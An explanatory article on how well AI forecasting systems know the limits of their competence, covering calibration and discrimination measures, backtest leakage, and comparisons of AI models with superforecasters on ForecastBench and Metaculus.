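# How well AI systems know the limits of their own competence on difficult, evolving forecasting tasks

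## What does it mean for an AI forecaster to know its own limits?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, can give probabilities for questions about the future, such as who will win an election, whether a ceasefire will hold, or how far a disease will spread. Some of these forecasts are good and some are poor, and a person who wants to act on one would like to know which it is before the outcome is known. The quickest thing to check is the system's stated confidence. In the sense this field mostly uses, an AI forecaster knows its own limits when that confidence rises and falls with its actual success. "Knows" here describes a track record, not inner experience, and anyone who has the forecasts and the outcomes can check it.

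From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded a forecasting competition. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* gives a sample question from it: would the Turkish government release the imprisoned Kurdish rebel leader Abdullah Öcalan before 1 April 2013? A language model working from the news of the preceding winter could have answered at three levels. It could have given an event probability, say a 3% chance of release. It could have added a self-assessed confidence, the chance that its own answer is right, perhaps an 80% chance that another day of reading would leave the figure below 5%. And it could have judged its competence, which is whether it generally does well on questions about what a government will do with a prisoner in the next few months.

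Event probability and confidence are easy to confuse, because a 3% chance that an event happens is also a 97% chance that "no" is the right answer. But a forecaster can be more or less sure of the 3% itself. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan et al., 2026) separates the two by treating the event probability as uncertain, so its program outputs a curve over possible probabilities. Two such curves, Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2), both average 60%, but the first puts most of its weight within about 7 percentage points of that average, while the second spreads it over about 20 points either side.

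A model can get any one of the three levels right and the others wrong. It might give a sensible 3% for Öcalan's release but report so little confidence in the figure that the user disregards it. It might put too much weight on a rumour and give 60%, but warn that the figure is unreliable, and then the warning is the only useful part of the answer. Or it might correctly report a good record on questions about government decisions and still give 60% on this one with great confidence.

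An AI forecaster's competence needs its own check because it varies so much from subject to subject that calling a model "good at forecasting" tells a user little. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) tested several families of models on real events and found that their ability depended heavily on the kind of question. Adding news articles raised accuracy in some subjects and lowered it in others, where models overweighted rumours or recent stories, or drifted from the question's definitions.

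### Calibration and discrimination

Öcalan stayed in prison. That fits a forecast of a 3% chance of release, but it also fits a forecast of 30% fairly well, so one outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was right. Judging that requires a long run of forecasts, which should be checked for two separate things.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and outcomes, so that about 70% of the events a forecaster puts at 70% occur. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. The meteorologist Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, used ten forecasts of rain to show how much the two can differ. It rained on three of the ten occasions. Brier pointed out that a forecaster who couldn't tell one occasion from another would do best to forecast 30% every time. That forecaster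 would be perfectly calibrated but have no discrimination. On Brier's error score, where lower is better, the constant 30% forecast scores 0.42 and the ten actual forecasts scored 0.19.

The opposite failure also occurs. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) describes a hypothetical person who answers 60% of general-knowledge questions correctly. She puts 90% confidence on every correct answer and 80% on every wrong one. Her average confidence is 86%, so she is badly overconfident, but her ratings separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Someone who had seen enough of her answers could tell from her ratings which ones were wrong.

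This makes poor calibration the easier fault to repair. Dai and colleagues applied a standard correction, which passes all of a model's probabilities through one fixed formula, to forecasts by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The correction cut the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency from about 10 percentage points to about 3. Discrimination stayed at 0.72, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because the formula keeps the forecasts in the same order and so cannot add information about which events will happen.

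Counting correct answers can miss all of this. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes how J. P. Finley, an army sergeant, reported the results of 2,803 tornado forecasts for districts of the United States in 1884, 96.6% of which were correct. Within two months a critic, G. K. Gilbert, noted that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time. Finley's forecasts were still more informative, because tornadoes followed 28 of his 100 warnings and only 23 of his 2,703 forecasts of no tornado.

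Both properties also apply to a forecaster's judgments of its own work. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, call them metacognitive calibration (being right 75% of the time when 75% confident) and metacognitive sensitivity (being more confident in right answers than in wrong ones). A model may forecast events reasonably well but judge its own forecasts badly. When Dai and colleagues asked models to state their confidence in each forecast, that confidence had little relation to the size of the error.

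### Uncertainty that knowledge would remove

The same probability can express uncertainty from chance, which the technical literature calls aleatoric, or uncertainty from ignorance, which it calls epistemic. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates this with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Most English speakers would give a 50% probability that the coin lands heads, and the same probability that "kichwa" means head rather than tail. They could look up the word in a dictionary, but nothing they could look up would tell them how the coin will land.

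A model that gives a 50% chance of an interest-rate rise may have read nothing about the central bank, or it may have read every speech by every committee member and found them evenly split. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the difference might not matter to someone who must decide at once, since the odds are the same either way. It does matter if the decision can wait, because the ignorant model should search for more information or decline to answer, while the well-informed one has little to gain from more reading.

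The two-way split is not entirely clean. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case in which all the available data come from one setting, where every result is a coin flip, while the question concerns another setting, where a hidden fact fixes the result. No amount of data from the first setting reveals anything about the hidden fact, but a single observation from the second reveals it completely. Much political uncertainty is similar. A thousand more news reports may reveal nothing more about a prime minister's private intentions, while one honest conversation would settle the matter. Young also proves that disagreement among separately trained networks, a common measure of ignorance, can shrink to zero while the ignorance remains.

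*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) concludes that uncertainty is reducible only relative to a stated resource. For a forecaster, that resource might be more search, a new poll, or another month of waiting. "Nobody could know this" usually means that nobody could know it from a particular body of evidence on a particular day.

### What makes a task difficult and evolving

Psychiatrists can draw on test results from thousands of patients, but an analyst forecasting the spillover from the Syrian civil war cannot observe thousands of Syrian civil wars, as *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) points out. The other civil wars on record are few and unlike one another. Russian nuclear threats over Ukraine have a precedent in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, but circumstances in 2023 were different. Sometimes the outcome itself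 is in dispute. In 2023, analysts were still arguing about whether the uneasy truces in parts of Syria counted as an end to hostilities.

The causes also change while the forecaster is still learning about them. A new government or weapon can make last year's patterns misleading. Causes interact as well, so a government that could survive either a drought or a currency crisis may fall if both happen at once. A forecaster that has learned the effects of each separately may have no examples of the two together.

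Outcomes can also take months or years to arrive, and each one gives only noisy feedback on the forecast. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, notes that the right forecast for rolling a six is one in six, yet on a single roll a forecaster who said 100% may get the best reward. Levy tested how much this noise hurts training by giving a small language model arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. In one version, the model received feedback on the true answer. In another, the program treated the answer as a percentage chance, randomly drew a yes or no with that probability, and gave feedback only on the draw. Levy ran the random version twice with different draws. One run ended up near the model trained on true answers, and the other near a model that received no useful feedback.

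Scarce feedback is a problem for human forecasters too. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* notes that overconfidence depends on how often people hear how their predictions turned out. It cites weather forecasters, who can often check their predictions the next day, as an especially well-calibrated group.

Most research on the confidence of language models used questions that already have answers, so a researcher can mark thousands of responses in an afternoon. Dai and colleagues point out that this research concentrated on mathematics and reasoning problems, and trivia questions are similar. A perfect system would be 100% confident in all its answers to such questions, whereas a perfect forecaster would still give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads. Good results on trivia therefore show that a model can detect gaps in what it has learned,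 which is only part of what a forecaster needs.

### How a language model produces a forecast

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. Its developers train it to do this on an enormous body of writing. When a user asks for a forecast, the model usually writes out some reasoning and then a figure such as "12%". The model generates that figure as text, like the rest of the answer, and it may not come from a separate calculation.

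Researchers can also use the probability the model assigns to "Yes" against "No" as its next word, instead of the probability it writes down. This gave worse-calibrated forecasts in tests by Dai and colleagues. The models wrote out their reasoning first, which often pushed the final probability close to 0 or 1.

A model learns nothing in training about events after a certain date, called the training cutoff. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that OpenAI gave 31 May 2024 as the cutoff for its reasoning model o3, but adds that a single date is a simplification. The cutoff is a handicap for users, but it lets researchers ask a model about later events that have already happened and mark the answers immediately. This method requires that the model really not know the outcomes. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found that instructing a model to disregard what it already knew was a poor substitute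 for genuine ignorance.

A model needs news to make a live forecast, and search tools supply it. A scaffold is the program that runs the model through the research, which may include breaking the question into parts, sending out searches, passing back the results, and averaging several attempts. *AIA Forecaster* reports a Brier score, the modern form of Brier's error measure, of 0.116 for a language model without search and 0.085 when the model could run its own searches step by step. Giving the model market prices without search closed about 42% of that gap. The weakest search method did roughly as well as no search on ForecastBench, a public forecasting test.

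Competence is therefore a property of the model and its tools together. The same model may be unreliable on a question with one search engine and fairly reliable with another, and it could not have learned in training which one an operator would attach.

### Where the subject comes from

Meteorologists were the first to study how well forecasters know their own limits. After Finley and Brier, the US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities nationwide in 1965. *Probability forecasting in meteorology* notes that this produced very large sets of forecasts for detailed evaluation. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from American programmes that weather forecasters could state reliable probabilities. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues applied the method to politics. Their Good Judgment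 Project recruited volunteers for the IARPA competition and won it four years running. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues report that a short training course, which included a warning against overconfidence, improved accuracy by 6% to 11% a year. The most accurate 2% of participants became known as superforecasters.

The question of self-knowledge came from psychology. The philosopher C. S. Peirce, who published a rival way of scoring Finley's tornado forecasts in 1884, also worked with Joseph Jastrow on some of the earliest experiments to collect confidence ratings. According to *Metacognitive deficits in major depressive disorder*, John Flavell introduced the word "metacognition" in 1979 for monitoring and judging one's own thinking. The paper stresses that people can perform a task well or badly without realising it.

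*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an early study of this question by the AI company Anthropic, found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format and could often judge whether an answer they had just produced was correct. The team also trained models to estimate, before answering, their chance of getting a question right. Models trained to do this on trivia could partly distinguish the mathematics and code problems they would solve from those they would not, but their estimates on these new tasks were poorly calibrated. The open-ended tasks, from trivia to programming, all had answers that already existed.

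Evidence is still mixed on whether models recognise the limits of their knowledge, according to *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026). Models are particularly poor at predicting how difficult a task will be when it is hard or unlike their training data, and forecasting questions about a changing world are often both.

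## How is that self-knowledge measured?

Suppose three forecasters forecast the same 100 events, and 40 of them happen. Forecaster A gives every event a 40% chance. B gives 40 of the events an 85% chance, and 34 of those happen. B gives the other 60 a 10% chance, and 6 of those happen. C sorts the events into the same two groups but gives them 99% and 1%. A does not distinguish likely events from unlikely ones, and C is overconfident. Some standard measures penalise both faults, and others penalise only one.

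| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.105 | 0.118 |
| Logarithmic score (lower is better) | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Brier skill score, compared with A | 0 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| AUROC, events that happened against those that didn't | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| AUROC, right answers against wrong ones | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.5 |

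### Scoring the probabilities

The Brier score takes the gap between each forecast $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$ (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), squares it, and averages over all $N$ questions:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

If B gives an event 85%, the squared error is 0.15², or 0.0225, when the event happens and 0.85², or 0.7225, when it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In 1950, Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every figure, so the constant 30% forecast that scored 0.42 then would score 0.21 now.

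The logarithmic score looks only at the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and takes minus its natural logarithm:

$$\text{Log score} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln(\text{probability given to the actual outcome})$$

Some forecasting sites leave out the logarithmic score's minus sign, so that higher is better. C is only slightly behind B on the Brier score but much further behind on the logarithmic score, at 0.56 against 0.36. On 12 questions, C gave a 1% chance to what happened, and those 12 account for 98% of its logarithmic total. If C had said 99.9% and 0.1% instead of 99% and 1%, its Brier score would have risen only from 0.118 to 0.120, but its logarithmic score would have risen to 0.83, which is worse than A's. The *Scores FAQ* from Metaculus, a large forecasting platform, describes the same trade-off for a single question, where going from 99% to 99.9% gains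 0.009 if the forecaster is right and loses 2.3 if wrong.

A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, compares this to a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome and can no longer play. Such a severe penalty suits decisions where one confident mistake is ruinous, but it also makes the score fragile, because one wrongly recorded outcome can outweigh hundreds of good forecasts. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, show that if a constant share of outcomes is recorded wrongly, a forecaster can score better by keeping its probabilities away from 0 and 1 than by reporting the true ones. They cite an automated system that got 1% to 5% of its outcomes wrong.

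Both scores are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting the probabilities it believes. Both are designed for yes-or-no questions or questions with a short list of options. Forecasts of a quantity, such as next year's inflation rate, need other tools, including interval scores for ranges.

A Brier score of 0.105 means little without something to compare it with. The Brier skill score supplies the comparison:

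$$\text{Skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier}}{\text{Brier of a reference forecast}}$$

With A as the reference, B has removed 56% of the error and C 51%. These scores depend heavily on the reference. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger use a constant 50% forecast as the reference and report that superforecasters captured 68% of the possible improvement on ForecastBench and OpenAI's model GPT-4.5 captured 60%. By that standard, even A has 4% skill, though it uses no information about individual questions. But A is also harder to beat than it looks, since nobody could have known in advance that exactly 40% of the events would happen. MacKay warns that the skill score stops being proper if the reference forecaster faces the same outcomes and gives anything other than equal odds.

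### Separating calibration from discrimination

The Brier score mixes the two properties together, so a poor score doesn't show which one is at fault. Murphy, who later wrote the history of Finley's tornado forecasts, divided it into three parts in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Sort the questions into groups that received the same forecast. Let $w_k$ be the share of questions in group $k$, $p_k$ the forecast for that group, $q_k$ the share of its events that happened, and $\bar{y}$ the share that happened overall. Then:

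$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is the weighted average of the squared difference between each group's forecast probability and its observed frequency, $\sum_k w_k (p_k - q_k)^2$. Resolution, $\sum_k w_k (q_k - \bar{y})^2$, measures how widely the groups' observed frequencies spread around the overall frequency. Uncertainty is $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$.

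*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives this in two steps. Within one group, the average squared error equals $(p_k - q_k)^2 + q_k(1-q_k)$. The first term is the squared difference between the forecast and the observed frequency, and the second is the variance of the outcomes, which no single forecast for the group could remove. Averaged over the groups, that variance equals the uncertainty minus the resolution.

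Uncertainty is 0.24 for all three forecasters, because it depends only on the events. The events in B's two groups happened 85% and 10% of the time, against 40% overall, which gives a resolution of 0.4 × 0.45² + 0.6 × 0.30², or 0.135. C has the same groups and so the same resolution. A larger reliability term means a less reliable forecaster. B's is zero. C's forecasts were 14 percentage points too high in the first group and 9 too low in the second, so its term is 0.4 × 0.14² + 0.6 × 0.09², or about 0.013. A's resolution and reliability terms are both zero. As *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) notes, a forecaster beats the base rate only if its resolution is larger than its reliability term.

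All of C's extra error can be repaired by reading its 99% as 85% and its 1% as 10%, which turns its forecasts into B's. No such relabelling helps A. In practice, someone has to estimate the 85% and the 10% from a limited record, and *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* finds that calculating the split from a sample makes the score that recalibration could reach look better than it is.

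Researchers on language models more often report expected calibration error, or ECE. It uses the same groups, usually called bins, but takes the plain gap between average forecast $\bar{p}_k$ and observed frequency instead of the squared one:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k w_k\,|\bar{p}_k - q_k|$$

For C, ECE is 0.4 × 0.14 + 0.6 × 0.09, or 0.11. ECE is zero for both A and B, so it cannot distinguish a forecaster with no information from one with a lot.

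AUROC has the opposite weakness, because it depends only on the order of the probabilities and not on their values. It is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen event that didn't, with ties counting as half. There are 40 × 60 = 2,400 such pairs. B puts 1,836 of them in the right order, ties on 528 and reverses 36, which gives 2,100 out of 2,400, or 0.875. C has the same order, so it gets the same score. A forecaster who gave the two groups 2% and 1% would also score 0.875, but those probabilities would be useless to anyone who took them literally.

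### Scoring confidence in one's own answers

Testing whether B can tell its good forecasts from its bad ones requires using the same measures to compare its confidence with whether its answers were right. An AUROC of 0.875 for events doesn't show that it can.

A simple way to measure self-knowledge is to turn each forecast into a yes-or-no answer with a confidence level. B's 85% becomes "yes" with 85% confidence, and its 10% becomes "no" with 90% confidence. B and C give identical answers and both get 88 of the 100 right. C is 99% confident every time, so it is overconfident by 11 points, and its confidence doesn't help identify the 12 wrong answers. Its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones is 0.5, the same as guessing, although its AUROC for events is 0.875. B's AUROC for right answers against wrong ones is only about 0.56, but this is weak evidence of poor self-knowledge because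 its two groups are almost equally hard (85% and 90% right), which leaves little difference to detect.

Researchers can also ask a model for a separate confidence rating and score that rating. The score still depends partly on how hard the questions were for the model, and psychologists developed a measure called meta-d′ to correct for this.

### How calibration figures mislead

ECE depends on how the researcher draws the bins. If all of C's forecasts go into one bin, the overestimates in one group cancel the underestimates in the other. The average forecast is then 40.2% and the observed frequency is 40%, so C's ECE falls from 0.11 to 0.002.

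Using too many bins causes a different problem. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier and measured its ECE in the usual way, with 15 bins of equal width. Across repeated samples of 200 cases, ECE was systematically large even though the true error was zero. With few cases per bin, the observed frequency differs from the true one by chance, and ECE counts every difference as an error, whichever direction it goes. If B answered another 100 questions and remained perfectly calibrated, chance alone would produce an average ECE of about 0.04, even with only two bins. A gap of 0.02 or 0.03 between two models tested on a few hundred questions is therefore weak evidence that one is better calibrated.

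Roelofs and colleagues found less bias when each bin held the same number of cases. They also tested whether the choice of measure affected which of three methods for correcting confidence was picked for each of ten image classifiers. Choosing by ECE gave the same method as a more careful estimate for three classifiers. Choosing by their own version of ECE, which adds bins for as long as accuracy keeps rising with confidence, gave the same method for seven.

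Murphy's split needs bins too. If every forecast is different and gets its own bin, each bin's frequency is 0 or 1, and every forecaster appears to have perfect resolution. Grouping the forecasts avoids this, but *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that the split then describes the rounded forecasts rather than the originals.

Even a correct calibration figure is an average, so it can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose that 20 of the events B put at 85% were election results and 20 were battles, and that all 20 election results happened but only 14 of the battles did. In total, 34 of the 40 events happened, which is exactly 85%. Yet B's forecasts were 15 points too low for elections and 15 points too high for battles, and a general who relied on B's overall calibration record would trust its battle forecasts too much. Checking calibration by subject would reveal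 these errors, but it leaves fewer questions in each check and brings back the problem of small samples.

Paleka and colleagues use a papal conclave to argue that calibration can even penalise useful forecasts. With 100 cardinals, giving each a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners and 0.5% to each of the others, and one of the five wins. Since 20% of the 10% forecasts and none of the 0.5% forecasts came true, the informed forecaster looks worse calibrated. This test is unfair because a conclave has only one winner, so the success rate among the five front-runners could only be 20% or zero, never 10%. The informed forecaster does get a better (lower) Brier score, at about 0.0085 against 0.0099.

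### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

A forecaster who knows that an event has probability $p$ can expect a Brier score of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for a fair coin and under 0.05 for an event with a 5% chance. Metaculus used this to answer critics who said its users' combined score of 0.207 on 64 questions about AI was close to chance. A perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect a score worse than 0.207 on questions whose probability lies between 30% and 70%. Metaculus also ran a simulation that assumed the combined forecasts were perfectly calibrated, and found that the score would still have exceeded 0.207 through bad luck nearly a quarter of the time.

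A forecaster can exploit this by choosing its questions. B could improve its average from 0.105 to 0.09 by declining to forecast the 40 more likely events. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves a general rule for which questions to skip. Under that rule, a forecaster with B's score would skip every question with a true probability between about 12% and 88%, even if it knew that probability exactly. These are often the questions users most want help with.

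ForecastBench deals with this by subtracting an estimate of each question's difficulty. The formula, given in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), is

$$\text{Adjusted}_i = \text{Brier}_i - \gamma_i + \bar{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the difficulty of question $i$ and $\bar{\gamma}$ is an average difficulty that puts the result back on a familiar scale. For questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes and the price works as a probability, $\gamma_i$ is the squared error of the market's own price. Suppose market prices would have scored 0.12 on B's questions. A fourth forecaster, D, scores 0.08 on a different set where market prices scored 0.06. D has the better raw score, but B beat the market by 0.015 and D lost to it by 0.02, so B ranks higher.

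Other questions come from data series, such as share prices or counts of riots, and have no market. For these, ForecastBench fits a statistical model that estimates each forecaster's skill and each question's difficulty together. This allows a comparison between two forecasters with no questions in common if a chain of other forecasters, sometimes a long one, connects them through shared questions. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5 shared no questions with the superforecasters, who gave their answers in July 2024, so the comparison ran entirely through other models. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute conceded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that this extrapolation grows less reliable over time, and announced a new round of human forecasts for that autumn. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*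 had raised the same objection in April, and it is sound even though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) cites a simulation by the institute in which adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the forecasters' true skill, compared with 0.64 for raw Brier scores. The adjustment assumes that a forecaster's edge over the market is the same on easy and hard questions, but when Dominus checked this against 423,396 forecasts, the average forecaster did best relative to the market where the market was least certain. Correcting for this barely changed the superforecasters' result, though it could matter more for a forecaster with an unusual mix of questions.

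Published scores can also change when the forecasts don't. Since March 2026 ForecastBench has reported a Brier Index. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) defines it as $100 \times (1 - \sqrt{\text{Brier score}})$. A scores 51 on this index and B scores 68. Dominus found that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed since 2024. The average difficulty $\bar{\gamma}$ had risen as harder questions entered the pool.

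Metaculus compares forecasters with one another. Its peer score is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and the average of everyone else's on the same question, signed so that higher is better. The scores on any question add up to zero. Over the 100 questions, B would average about +25, C −4 and A −21. C scores below average, despite a Brier score less than half of A's, because the logarithmic score penalizes its 12 confident mistakes so heavily. A peer score also depends on the competition, and +25 against weak forecasters may reflect less skill than +5 against strong ones. To rank AI models that forecast at different times, Metaculus converts their head-to-head peer scores into a single skill rating for each model, with OpenAI's GPT-4o arbitrarily set at zero.

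Scores from different tournaments can be adjusted for question difficulty, and the adjusted scores are much better than raw averages for ranking forecasters. Every adjustment rests on some assumption about what makes a question hard, so MacKay is strictly correct to conclude that there is no fair way to compare scores across tournaments. This uncertainty matters most when two forecasters have close scores.

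### Tests on past events

Researchers who cannot wait for outcomes use backtests, in which a model forecasts as if from some past date. The test fails if the model's training data reveals what happened, and even a faint trace of the outcome can distort the result. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, consider a forecast that leaked information moves a fraction $w$ of the way to the truth. Its squared error falls by a share $w(2-w)$. For example, a 30% forecast for an event that happened has a squared error of 0.49. If leaked information moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 65%, the error drops by three quarters, to about 0.12. Leakage also makes a model's self-knowledge look better than it is, because a model trained on traces of an outcome is likely to be both right and confident about it.

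Researchers usually check for leakage by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, and suspect it if the model did better on the earlier ones. Zhang and Stadie tried this on five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so that no model could have memorised an answer. The check still flagged four of the five. A model's training legitimately helps it more with events in the months just after its cutoff than with later ones, and this decline looks just like leakage. Zhang and Stadie prove that no amount of backtest data can separate the two without outside information.

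Zhang and Stadie offer two ways to test for leakage. The first is to look for a sudden jump in a model's error at its training cutoff. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, while memorised answers stop at the cutoff, so a jump there suggests leakage. The second is to compare the model with a similar one that could not have seen any of the outcomes. When they applied these methods to frontier models, they found one sign of leakage at a cutoff. In five other models that looked suspicious on the usual check, they found no significant leakage at the dates they tested.

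A model's stated cutoff date can be wrong. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023. When told that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. They acknowledge that this could have been a guess, since the press was already discussing a visit. They still recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff.

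Search tools can also leak later information, even when results are limited by date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to January to September of that year. One page was dated January but mentioned the prize. Correctly dated pages can leak information too, because today's search engine ranks them. A search for "jan 6" limited to the years before 2020 returned articles about American politics, an association that began with the attack on the US Capitol in 2021.

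The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, and a researcher includes the question in a backtest in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model can deduce from the 2025 test date that the answer is "no", because a "yes" could not have been confirmed yet. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set and at least 10% in another revealed their answers this way. They propose keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the date of the test.

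Questions written from news reports after the events have a related fault, because newspapers report what happened far more than what didn't. One such set included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Few people would think to ask that unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could correctly answer over 80% of the yes-or-no questions in this set.

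Selecting which cases to test can distort scores even without giving away any answers. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which tests models on simulated worlds, analyzes the effect of picking worlds so that the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A forecaster with the right probability for the worlds before selection then generally scores worse than one that always answers 50%.

### Live tournaments

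In a live test, models forecast before anyone knows the answers, so they cannot have memorised the answers or found them by searching. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) releases new questions every two weeks and gives the teams behind the models 24 hours to respond. It scores each market question provisionally against the latest crowd forecast until the question resolves. Metaculus runs seasonal tournaments for forecasting programs and asks professional forecasters to answer about 100 of the same questions each time.

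A live score can still mislead readers about what a model knows. ForecastBench shows models the market price for some questions, and Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 had mostly copied it, with a correlation of 0.994 between its forecasts and the prices. The resulting score mostly measures the market, although deferring to a better forecaster may be good judgment. According to Dominus, 442 of 527 ForecastBench entries had done significantly worse than the market price by August 2026, and none had beaten it by more than chance would explain across so many entries.

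Luck is also harder to rule out than the number of questions suggests. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that, in September 2024, forecasts hundreds of questions about American politics in 2025, many of which depend on who wins the presidential election. A model should average over both results, but one that assumes a particular winner has about an even chance of scoring very well on the whole set. If enough models enter, one that assumed the right winner will probably come first, so the leader of a single tournament may be overconfident and lucky. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods with different starting dates, so that no single event decides the results of more than one period.

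## Are the probabilities AI systems give to future events reliable?

By late 2026, the best AI forecasting systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions in public tournaments. It is less clear whether the systems' probabilities are reliable. The tournaments mostly report accuracy, and the recent studies of calibration tested language models on their own, without the research and averaging that the best systems add.

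### How accurate the forecasts are

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported that the best model on ForecastBench had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, and projected that models would catch up in November 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported in July 2026, four months earlier than projected, that models had probably caught up. The leading entry, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news, discards old or irrelevant results, and collects forecasts from several language models. Another model then uses the reasoning behind these forecasts to produce the final probability. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were close behind.

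"Parity" here means only that the institute's tests could not rule out equal accuracy. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally good, luck alone would give the superforecasters a lead at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For the xAI and Google DeepMind entries the figure was 14% to 16%, so the superforecasters may well have a real lead that the benchmark is too small to detect. The human data are also limited. Dominus counts 39 superforecasters, who forecast once, in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. Until the institute publishes its new round of human forecasts, ForecastBench can support no stronger claim than "about equal".

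Metaculus has a more direct comparison, because its professionals and its bots (the forecasting programs that people enter) answer the same questions in the same season. It sets a team of ten professionals against a team of the ten bots that did best on other questions. For a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts, and the bots' score is

$$100 \times \ln\left(\frac{\text{bots' probability for what happened}}{\text{professionals' probability for what happened}}\right)$$

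In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed the professionals by an average of 20 points. This is equivalent to giving the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did, such as 49% where they gave 60%. By spring 2026 the deficit had shrunk to 1.25 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a deficit of 0.26 points for the summer, equivalent to giving about 59.8% where the professionals gave 60%. Two equally good teams would differ by at least that much 93.5% of the time.

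The professionals look stronger when individuals are compared rather than teams. Four of the ten beat every individual bot in the summer tournament, down from nine in the spring. Part of the reason is that teamwork helped the bots. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams were not necessarily better, as a team of all 274 bots in the summer scored −12.08. The individual professionals could also draw on one another's judgment, because in the spring they could read each other's forecasts and comments. They had three days for each question, while the bots had an hour and a half and worked separately.

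Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, where they compete with human forecasters on one leaderboard. De Neufville (2026) notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places in August 2026, including first. De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, but had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat top human performance on traditional forecasting questions. The tournament results support the claim that the best systems equal top humans, but do not yet establish that they beat them.

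### What good accuracy implies about calibration

A forecaster can be accurate and still badly calibrated. Suppose it gives 68% to every event that happens and 32% to every event that doesn't. Its Brier score is 0.10, about the same as the best ForecastBench model had in 2025. But the events it puts at 68% always happen, so its probabilities are off by 32 points.

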